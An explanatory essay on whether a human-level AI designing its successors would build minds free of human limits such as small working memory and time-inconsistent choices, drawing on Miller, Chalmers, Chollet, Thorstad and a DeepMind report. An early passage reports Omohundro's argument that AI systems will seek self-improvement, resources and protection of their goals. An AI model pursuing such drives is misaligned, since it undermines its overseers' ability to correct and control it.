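# Would advanced AI design minds without human cognitive limits?

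## What the question asks

A cognitive limit is a limit on what a mind can hold, process, learn or pursue that comes from how the mind is built. For example, a person can keep only a few things in mind at once, needs years to learn a profession, and often drops a long-term plan when something pleasant turns up nearby. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines that can do the intellectual work people do, which includes designing AI. If a machine became about as capable as a person and began designing minds, would those minds have our limits?

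That is really three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. An AI system at human level could build a mind more capable than a human one.
2. It would choose to.
3. The resulting mind would lack particular limits that human minds have, such as a small short-term memory.

The designer is the system, or group of systems, that decides how to build another mind. The successor is the mind it builds, which may be a changed version of the designer.

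I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines could take over their own improvement. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, also thought this possible, but said AI had not yet reached the level at which the process could begin. An AI that could design a better mind might not want to, however. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, reports two positions on what intelligent machines would want. Steve Omohundro used economic theory to argue that they will want to improve themselves, gather resources and protect their goals. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and Yampolskiy adds that someone could build a system with no final goals, which would have little motive to do anything. The two positions are compatible if a better successor would help with nearly every goal a designer might have, which depends a good deal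 on whether the designer could trust the successor to keep the same goal. People would probably set the task, so the choice to build a better mind would be partly theirs.

A more capable mind can still have human limits. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many possible minds by imagining one mind with a delay inserted after every step of computation, lasting one nanosecond in the first version, two in the next, and so on. These minds can solve comparable problems and differ only in speed. Similarly, a human mind sped up a thousandfold but otherwise unchanged would get far more done in a day, yet lose track of a long telephone number just as easily as before. A limit can also disappear without making a mind any cleverer. McCarthy observed that "digit span", the number of digits a person can hear and repeat back, correlates well with other intellectual abilities in children, but that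 the task is trivial for even very limited computers.

Yampolskiy also describes human minds as a tiny and very uniform region in the space of possible minds. A successor could still fall inside that region, because the size of the space is weak evidence of where a designer would look. A designer that had learned from human writing might well start with human-like minds.

### Human level and beyond

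In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a system as human-level if it does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This definition sets a minimum for most tasks but no maximum, so a system that plans and argues like an ordinary person but can read a shelf of books in minutes is still human-level. The DeepMind group expects the first human-level system to be superhuman at many things from the start, since current models already are and fall short mainly in generality.

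This unevenness is easiest to see in memory and speed. Today's language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text) can take in several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster internal processing, a working memory that can be far larger than a person's, the ability to move to a better computer, exact copying of a system along with everything it has learned, and the pooling of experience among copies. Most of these come from the hardware or from how easily software can be copied, so a system could have them without reasoning any better than other systems.

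So some human limits would be missing before any AI system had designed anything. For those limits, the question becomes whether a designer would ever have reason to add one.

The same unevenness could also count against the designer. The median person cannot design a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. A system that matched the median person at everything, including AI research, would therefore be useless as a designer. The claim about ability requires either a system that is human-level in general and at least as good as a competent AI researcher at AI research, or a great many copies of a system that can make up through numbers and persistence for what each copy lacks.

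Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people on nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding definition, in which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, do not qualify. A successor could fall far short of this and still be more capable than a human mind, so doubts about superintelligence do not settle whether a designer could improve on us a little. People might also design a superintelligence themselves, for instance by building ever larger versions of existing systems, but that would not show what an AI designer would choose.

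"More capable" also needs a measure. The DeepMind paper uses one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The paper uses this definition to guide its reasoning and doesn't try to score anything with it. Because the measure is an average, a successor could score higher overall and still be worse than a person at some tasks.

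### How much fits in mind

Working memory is the small store of information that a mind keeps active while it thinks. Older work mostly calls it short-term or immediate memory. To see how small it is, read this string once, at about one digit a second, then look away and repeat it:

101000100111001110

People can usually remember about nine binary digits, so a string of eighteen, such as 101000100111001110, is too long for most. But a person can split it into threes and replace each group with a number from 0 to 7, where 000 is 0, 001 is 1, 010 is 2, and so on up to 111, which is 7. The string becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6. Six digits are easy to remember, and anyone who knows the code can turn them back into the original eighteen.

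The string comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), the paper that made the limit famous. In it, the psychologist George Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith gave small groups five or ten minutes to study recoding schemes of this kind. With every scheme, people could repeat longer strings of ones and zeros, although the gain was smaller than Smith and Miller had expected.

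The trick works because memory span depends on the number of chunks, units that a person has learned to treat as one thing, and hardly at all on how much information each chunk carries. Miller had first guessed that memory holds a fixed number of bits, where a bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the seven digits that people can typically recall carry about 23. If the guess were right, people should remember only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, because each word carries about 10 bits. In an experiment that Miller cites, they remembered about five.

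Seven was never a firm figure. Miller noticed the number in several unrelated kinds of experiment and suspected that its recurrence was a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, drew on a wide range of data to put the real capacity at three to five chunks. Part of the difference arises because people rehearse or regroup what they are trying to remember. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, describe earlier work in which people who could not silently rehearse a list of words recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. Spans also vary with the material, and the studies gathered in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (2019) include spans of around eight for digits, four to five for colours, and only one or two for shaded cubes.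 *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) shows that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource. Even so, three or four chunks is the better-supported figure for what people hold without rehearsing or regrouping, and seven is a fair description of how many digits they can recall.

Chunking makes it harder to say what it would mean for a successor to lack this limit. The successor might have room for thousands of chunks, or it might have room for only four, each as rich as a textbook chapter, and still hold far more than any person. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, but its size is measured by length of text rather than number of chunks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

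### Near and distant goals

The other limit concerns time. People have goals for this afternoon and goals for the next thirty years, and they have to divide their time between them. Part of this limit applies to any agent with finite resources, not just humans. A machine with a fixed supply of computing power would have to decide how much to use on its current task and how much on getting better at later ones. Even a superintelligence would face this choice, since physical law and the difficulty of some computations would still limit it, as Genewein and colleagues stress.

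Humans are peculiar in how they make the division. Suppose someone can have $100 in a year or $110 a week after that. The extra week seems like nothing, so they choose the $110. A year later, the choice is between $100 today and $110 next week, and they take the $100. They have learned nothing new about the money or themselves, but both rewards are now a year closer. Preferring the larger, later reward from far off and switching to the smaller one as it comes near is called time inconsistency.

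Discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, need not produce this switch. An agent that takes off the same percentage for every week of delay will rank the 100 and the 110 in the same order from any distance, however impatient it is. A designed mind would still have to divide its effort between near and distant goals, because any finite agent must. The open question is whether it would also keep changing its mind about them.

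### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, suspected in his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that humanity had reached a plateau. His evidence was rather thin, namely that nobody had clearly outdone Archimedes or Shakespeare. He proposed that people should eventually replace their brains with machinery built atom by atom. The most useful part of the essay is a figure from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took tests of what they remembered. People in these experiments never learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for any length of time.

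A person who learned 2 bits per second for twelve hours a day would learn 86,400 bits a day and a little over three billion in a hundred years, less than a compact disc held in 1994. At that rate, memorising the complete works of Shakespeare, which Minsky put at 130 million bits, would take at least four years.

Minsky granted that the experiments do not much resemble ordinary life. The estimate also measures how fast people add to long-term memory, whereas Miller's limit concerns how much they hold in mind at one moment. Still, Minsky thought the brain's hundred trillion or so connections left plenty of room for a few billion bits. If so, the bottleneck is the rate of learning, and a designer could try to raise it without adding storage. Minsky also expected people to build "mind-children", a term from the roboticist Hans Moravec, that think a million times faster than we do, so that half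 a minute would feel to them like a year. The essay bears on whether better minds are possible, but because the builders it describes are people, it bears hardly at all on what an AI designer would want.

McCarthy was less keen to start again. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), he asked what mental structures a robot would need from the start to learn about the world as children do. He was arguing against the blank slate, the idea that a learning machine could begin with nothing and learn everything from experience. In his 2007 slides for a talk of the same title, he argued that evolution has given babies good prejudices about the world, and that a robot child should have them too. One example comes from an experiment that Elizabeth Spelke repeated with two-month-olds. The babies watched one object pass behind a screen and another come out on the far side, as though the first had struck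 it. With the screen gone, they looked longer when the first object stopped short and the second moved off anyway, apparently because they had expected a collision behind the screen. McCarthy wanted the robot to have expectations like these, along with focused curiosity, some ability to examine its own thinking, and a grasp of what he called goal regression (to do A, first do B, and to do B, first do C).

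McCarthy's robot mostly keeps what children have, "but sometimes we can do better". The slides do not list a larger short-term memory among the improvements. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, however, McCarthy named short-term memory, along with speed and the ability to form lasting memories, as what he took to make some people more intelligent than others. He thought computers had plenty of speed and memory but lacked the intellectual mechanisms, because programmers did not yet understand those mechanisms well enough to write them down. This description of AI is dated, since current systems learn much of what nobody knew how to write down, but memory may still be easy to provide in a machine. McCarthy also thought an artificial mind could very likely be organised differently from ours to good effect, and he doubted that anyone was serious about imitating all the peculiarities of the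 human mind.

Sparks (2001), in the student commentary *McCarthy: The Well Designed Child*, objected that the 1997 paper's list of innate structures leaves out desire, without which a child would have no reason to explore anything. The objection also applies to the designer. McCarthy and Minsky both explain what a builder could improve, but in both cases the desire to improve it comes from a human designer.

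### The available evidence

Nobody has yet seen a human-level AI system freely design a mind, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments address what such a system could do, and what it would want if it had certain kinds of goals. Evolutionary reasoning can suggest why human minds have their limits and which of those reasons would not apply to a machine. Experiments on people and small neural networks test whether a limit ever helps a learner. In some trials, AI systems already design other AI systems, but people set the task and decide what counts as success. Deployed models show which human limits current AI lacks, mostly because of choices human engineers made.

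Expert forecasts are about the event itself, but they are judgements made in advance. Genewein and colleagues warn that if AI speeds up AI research, small errors about the rate of progress compound quickly, so the middle forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

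## The argument that a human-level designer could build a more capable mind

The standard argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

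The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a missing step in the argument. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine is within the range of what people can design. The machine can design things beyond that range, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs.

This argument assumes a designer above human level, so it does not apply to a human-level one. A machine only as capable as the people who built it can design what they can, which seems to mean another machine like itself. For it to design a more capable one, its method of making minds must still have room for improvement.

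### Extendible methods

Chalmers's own version starts lower and has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. If there is, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then within further decades there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

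Each premise includes the condition that nothing interferes, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building better machines. Chalmers thought motivational problems were the most likely obstacles, but they affect what a designer would choose to do more than what it could do.

Anyone who asks what a human-level AI would design has already accepted Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. His defence of that premise includes one useful observation: evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence of its own, so a maker can be less intelligent than what it makes. It is harder to say how easily evolution did this. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that almost never happens. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The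 Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to commentators.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, better sex need not produce more intelligent babies. Emulating a brain, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has the same shortcoming, because once the simulation behaves like the original, a more exact simulation will be no more intelligent. Someone could still modify the simulated brain or run it faster, but that would be a different method. Ordinary software is more promising, because programmers have found something to improve in almost every program. Machine learning is also more promising, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run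 more of it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a good test of the idea. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, but nobody expects one. Chalmers replied that no simple extension of ordinary training seems likely to produce a superteacher, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may impose diminishing returns. A designer of minds can get around any such limit by changing the pupil's brain.

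Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report that performance often improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The improvement approximately follows a power law, which means that each equal percentage cut in error multiplies the input needed by the same factor. Continued improvement therefore takes much larger inputs, but these have grown quickly. Over roughly the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on computing power by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

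Chalmers's premise is that *we* will be able to extend the method, but this argument requires a human-level AI designer to be able to extend it itself. If human AI researchers can make the next improvement, so can a system that matches them at their work. Matching the median person would not be enough, since the median person cannot design a neural network.

Someone who rejects the second premise could hold that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, that there is no easy way to get from our level to a higher one, or that we can create intelligence only up to exactly our own level. Chalmers found these possibilities implausible but didn't claim to refute them. It would be odd if evolution had recently reached the maximum possible intelligence, or if the ability to build minds stopped exactly at the builder's level. This seems a good reason to expect that minds somewhat more intelligent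 than ours are possible, but it is a much weaker guide to how much more intelligent they could be.

### Gains that last and gains that fade

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument, but his evidence for it is slight. He observes that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design, as between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who invents nothing important. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on the paper concentrated on this thesis.

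The argument needs the proportionality thesis to reach superintelligence, but to reach a single mind more capable than ours it depends mainly on the extendible method, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a human-level designer has a capability of 1 and its first successor is 10% more capable. After that, the gain might stay at 10% a generation, shrink slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, or 10% divided by the generation number), or halve each generation. Chalmers uses the halving pattern to illustrate how the proportionality thesis could fail.

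| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

With a steady gain, capability after *n* generations is 1.1 to the power *n*, which passes a hundred times the human level at generation 49. With slowly shrinking gains, capability never stops rising, but it takes about 620 generations to double. With halving gains, capability is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, a product that never reaches 1.22. Halving gains therefore produce no explosion, but the last successor is still about a fifth more capable than the original designer, and most of the improvement comes in the first three generations.

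The top row of the table is the same in every column because one successful generation is enough to produce a mind more capable than the designer, even if the first gain is 1% instead of 10%. Chalmers made much the same point when Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that going past human level needs only a small, finite amount of extension.

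The arithmetic assumes the first gain, and only the argument for an extendible method can support that assumption. The most capable people also exceed the median, so a successor that is 21% more capable than a median designer might still fall short of a very good mathematician. It would be "more capable than human" in a modest sense, but perhaps would not satisfy Chalmers's second premise.

Nobody has a measure on which "10% more intelligent" has a very exact meaning. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, someone can almost certainly rescale that measure, for example by taking logarithms, so that the argument fails. The smaller claim that a human-level designer could build a more capable mind is safer, because it only ranks the two minds, and rescaling changes the distance between them but not their order.

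The table also leaves out how long a generation lasts. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, argued in 1985 that faster machines would design still faster ones in less and less time. In Chalmers's version, each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By an outside clock, the generations take two years, then one, then six months, so an infinite number would fit into four years, which physics rules out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an article from the AI research group Forethought, treats the length of a generation as the key quantity and predicts that the fastest growth would probably end once designers could not shorten it any further. The length of a generation greatly affects how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, but has little bearing on whether the first successor would be an improvement.

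Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming is a plausible candidate, since better programmers may write systems that program better still. Traits that go along with programming ability will then rise too, but others may not. Chalmers found it easier to believe that scientific ability would rise than that wisdom or happiness would. A designer could therefore build a succession of minds that were much better than people at building minds but no better at many other things.

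### A brain on its own

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, observes that billions of human brains have existed and none, on its own, has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, other people, and the books and tools that a civilisation accumulates, as well as the brain. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language or ordinary human abilities, and Chollet doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus would last more than a few days. He therefore thinks a better brain would not, by itself, be much better at solving problems.

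Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He and Chollet disagree partly about whether one mind can be more intelligent than another in general, or only at particular tasks. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. The theorem is true, but it gives every possible problem equal weight, including countless problems with no pattern. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see Chollet use it to draw conclusions about AI.

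Yudkowsky illustrates the point with coin tosses. One simple predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A better one uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule adapts to a coin of any bias, but it would miss a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. None of these predictors does better than chance on a fair coin, but in a world with patterns, Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed guess, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule. It is hard to see why people would be the most general predictors possible.

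Yudkowsky answers the point about billions of brains by arguing that the limits of individual people are a bad guide to the limits of machines. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go well enough to beat the best professionals after three days of playing against itself, which no person could have done alone. The example is not decisive, because a game of Go ends with a clear winner, while a designer of minds has no such clear measure of success. But it disproves the general rule that a lone machine cannot do anything a lone human cannot.

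Chollet's points about upbringing and culture have a more direct answer. Chalmers says that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, the makers of an AI can supply them. A human-level AI would also have our textbooks, research papers and software from the start, unlike a child in the wilderness. Chollet's remark is about one brain working alone, but the designer might be thousands of cooperating systems.

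Chollet disputes less than the title of his essay suggests. He thinks that civilisation as a whole may eventually create superhuman AI, and that AIs will contribute to that civilisation, but he denies that one AI could do this by itself or that progress would speed up dramatically. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves recursively, but says the process is typically not explosive because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. These views are compatible with a group of AI systems building a mind somewhat better than ours.

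### Research gets harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the assumption of sustained growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry added enough money and labour to offset an eighteenfold fall in its research productivity.

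Thorstad adds that one slow component can hold back a whole system. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole can run at most ten times faster. He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. Rapid growth can also stop. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026.

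Two objections from Thorstad considerably weaken Chalmers's remark about Turing. The first is that it relies on a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The second is that it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. This distinction matters even for a modest successor, because a human-level designer would need skill at building minds, which general intelligence does not guarantee.

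One reply is that research can speed up even as it gets harder. Suppose each doubling of capability takes three times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI researchers do four times as much work in a month, because they are faster, better and more numerous, then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If they can do only twice as much, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last. Genewein and colleagues describe the same opposition between accelerating and decelerating forces, and warn that the difference between the two is hard to measure early on.

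In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the possibility of strong growth with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. They also distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the objections are much less compelling against the weak one. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that copies of one AI researcher would contribute as much as the same number of different people. One author replied with the example of an imaginary researcher, Ava. Copies of Ava would bring no new ideas or training, but they could retrain, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to settle for less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. That worry is fair for very large numbers of copies,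 though a designer could presumably vary them.

Even if all these replies failed, Thorstad's case would not refute the smaller claim, because it is directed at claims of growth over many orders of magnitude. He grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also does not doubt that people could improve an emulated brain once they had one, or that the first improvements might come quickly.

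### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch raises a different difficulty in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. Similarly, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. If human minds are universal in a similar sense, a designer could build a mind that improves on ours in speed and memory, but not a higher kind of mind.

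Yudkowsky often asks people who think superhuman intelligence is impossible why their argument does not also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Deutsch can answer that if people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, that particular jump cannot happen twice. But universality is hard to test, because whenever a person fails to understand something, a defender of the idea can say that the person needed more time.

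Even if Deutsch is right that human minds are universal, more speed and memory would still make a mind much more capable. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years, or about 158 million seconds. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if AI algorithms were already close to the best possible. Universality describes what a mind could do with unlimited time and paper, which nobody has. A person could in principle carry out every step of a modern chess program by hand, but wouldn't live long enough to choose a move.

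Deutsch's view also allows for a successor with a better memory than ours. That might mean a larger long-term memory or the ability to hold more in mind at once, and only the second would remove the limit Miller described.

### What differences between people show

The brains of the slowest and the cleverest people are almost identical in design. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this similarity does not show that the human range is narrow, or that an AI which reached the bottom of it would soon pass the top. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike. Some do several hundred miles an hour, while others barely crawl, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. Fixing the broken ones might take an afternoon, but someone who has just built a first car that manages two miles an hour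 has perhaps two centuries of engineering ahead before it matches the fast ones. The cleverest people may likewise be better-working examples of the same design.

Grace suggests that harmful mutations may cause much of the variation in human intelligence. The amount of variation would then depend on how often such mutations arise and how strongly natural selection removes them, not on how hard it is to design a better brain. This further weakens the comparison between Turing and an average person.

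The case for extendible methods does not rest on human variation, so it still stands. Grace's suggestion even implies a modest way to improve on human minds. If nearly everyone carries some harmful mutations, a designer could build a mind better than any living person's by following the human plan and leaving out the faults, without inventing anything new. Nobody knows how much better it would be, and it would still have every limit of the plan itself.

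The range of human intelligence doesn't set an upper limit on how capable a mind can be. Yudkowsky argues from genetics that complex mental machinery has to be common to nearly everyone. If an ability needs ten separate parts, and half the population carries each part, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, and natural selection can hardly favour a combination that rare. Even Einstein therefore had much the same machinery as other people, so we can learn little from his abilities about what different machinery could do.

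### Four routes past human level

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. The most familiar is scaling, which means using more computing power, bigger models and more data. Scaling needs no new ideas in principle, but brute force alone rarely solves hard problems, and much of the progress so far has come from searching more efficiently. The second route is a new paradigm, such as a new kind of network or training procedure, which Genewein and colleagues consider nearly impossible to forecast. Third, many human-level systems could combine into a group that solves problems none of its members could solve alone, as a research institute does. Fourth, AI systems could improve AI systems, as today's already do to some degree by speeding up programming.

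Recursive improvement, the last of these, covers more than redesign. Genewein and colleagues distinguish changes to an AI's code and hardware, which they liken to genetic evolution, from the accumulation of useful data, papers and tools, which they liken to culture. Systems can also specialise and divide up the work. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, became superhuman by accumulating data while its design stayed fixed. A successor could gain a great deal in this way and still keep whatever limits its design imposed, because removing those would require changes to its code or hardware.

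The DeepMind group lists seven obstacles and offers possible counters to each. Developers may run out of good human text to train on later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse, though simulations and practice may provide better material. Money, energy and chips may not keep up with demand. Research may get harder, as Thorstad expects. Governments or the public may force a deliberate slowdown, unless competition between companies and countries proves stronger. These obstacles could delay a better mind or make it expensive, but they don't show that nobody could build one. Neural networks may also be the wrong technology altogether. That is a reason to doubt that the present route will lead to human-level AI, so it bears less on what such a system could do once it existed.

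One obstacle to building a mind more capable than ours is what the DeepMind group calls the evaluation problem. A designer needs to tell whether a candidate is better than its predecessor, but people do not yet know how to score general ability above the human level. AI systems could help to write and mark the tests. For a small improvement, a designer could also rely on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs that can be tested, although a successor that did well on those might be no better at anything else.

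The other is the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. If so, AI could level off near human level because it had learned what people had to teach. That would not be a coincidence, so Chalmers's point about unlikely coincidences does not count against it. A new paradigm in which systems learn more from interacting with the world might overcome the barrier.

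Genewein and colleagues nevertheless judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Their answer to the abstraction barrier is that collectives could go far beyond human level even if individual systems did not. They note that running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent. A million human-level systems might outperform any company or university while each remained as limited as before. Their judgement is therefore strong support for more capable organisations of AI systems, but weaker support for a single mind more capable than ours.

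## Why human minds have limits, and which reasons lapse for a machine

To judge which human limits a designer could leave out, we need to know why people have them. Some exist because a better brain would have required our ancestors to eat too much, a constraint that machines don't have. Others may help us think, and removing those would make a mind worse.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed a test for sorting these cases. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes meant to improve people, which often backfire because the body is far more complicated than anything engineers have built. Anyone proposing an improvement should therefore first ask why we have not already evolved that way. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

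Some human limits may reflect conditions that have since changed. Our ancestors were often short of food and most people in rich countries are not, so a trait that once used too much energy may now be worth having. Adapting a design to new conditions can take much less skill than creating it, as with fitting a car with tyres for icy roads.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make anyone happy or good at mathematics, so it may also have favoured something other than what we want. A less skilled designer could then still change its work to suit our goals better, just as a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW could turn one into a crude rain collector that is better at collecting rain than the original car.

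Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design. Living cells build with proteins in water, so no animal has grown a silicon chip. Evolution also proceeds by small changes, and can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. The appendix may be an example. Our ancestors would probably have been better off without one, because appendicitis can kill. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection may have had no way to shrink it away gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. Even a change that evolution can reach may take too long to spread. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier paper, considers a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% and starts at a frequency of one in ten thousand. It needs 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or about 230,000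 years at 25 years a generation.

If none of these answers fits, the limit probably does something useful that nobody has noticed. Sleep, for example, saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful. But it also has other functions that scientists poorly understand, so a drug that let people sleep less might do hidden harm. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out its use before removing it. A good answer to the test removes only one reason for doubt, since a limit can have several causes.

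A designer that builds a mind from scratch is not modifying a finely tuned body, so hidden side effects are less of a risk. Bostrom and colleagues also grant that expecting to beat evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances. The test is still useful, because a limit that we cannot trace to the body or to how evolution works may come from the nature of thinking or learning, in which case a machine would face it too.

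### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it accounts for 60% of total metabolism, according to Bostrom and Sandberg. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy meant more time searching for food or less energy for everything else. Bats that hunt in open spaces need a lot of food but little cleverness, and their brains are relatively small.

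Birth also limited brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which cannot widen much in an animal that walks upright. Being born with a smaller head and growing more afterwards would have meant a longer childhood, which was very dangerous for our ancestors. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed these limits even for people, and neither limit ever applied to computers.

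It is less clear how much a bigger brain would help. The two papers report correlations of 0.33 and 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability among people, so size accounts for about 11 to 16% of the variation in ability. These correlations cover the narrow range of human brain sizes, so they are a poor guide to a brain a thousand times larger.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the brain "an extremely specific and limited organ" and lists other limits, including its memory capacity, the reliability of its parts, and how fast information can get in and out. The brain's roughly one hundred billion neurons (nerve cells) fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at up to a few hundred metres a second. A modern chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times the top firing rate, and light travels about a million times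 as fast as a nerve signal.

These speeds also affect how large a mind can be. At 150 metres a second, a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a head 15 centimetres wide. Light would cross a warehouse 100 metres long in a third of a microsecond, so the distant parts of a machine that size could exchange signals much faster than the two sides of a brain can.

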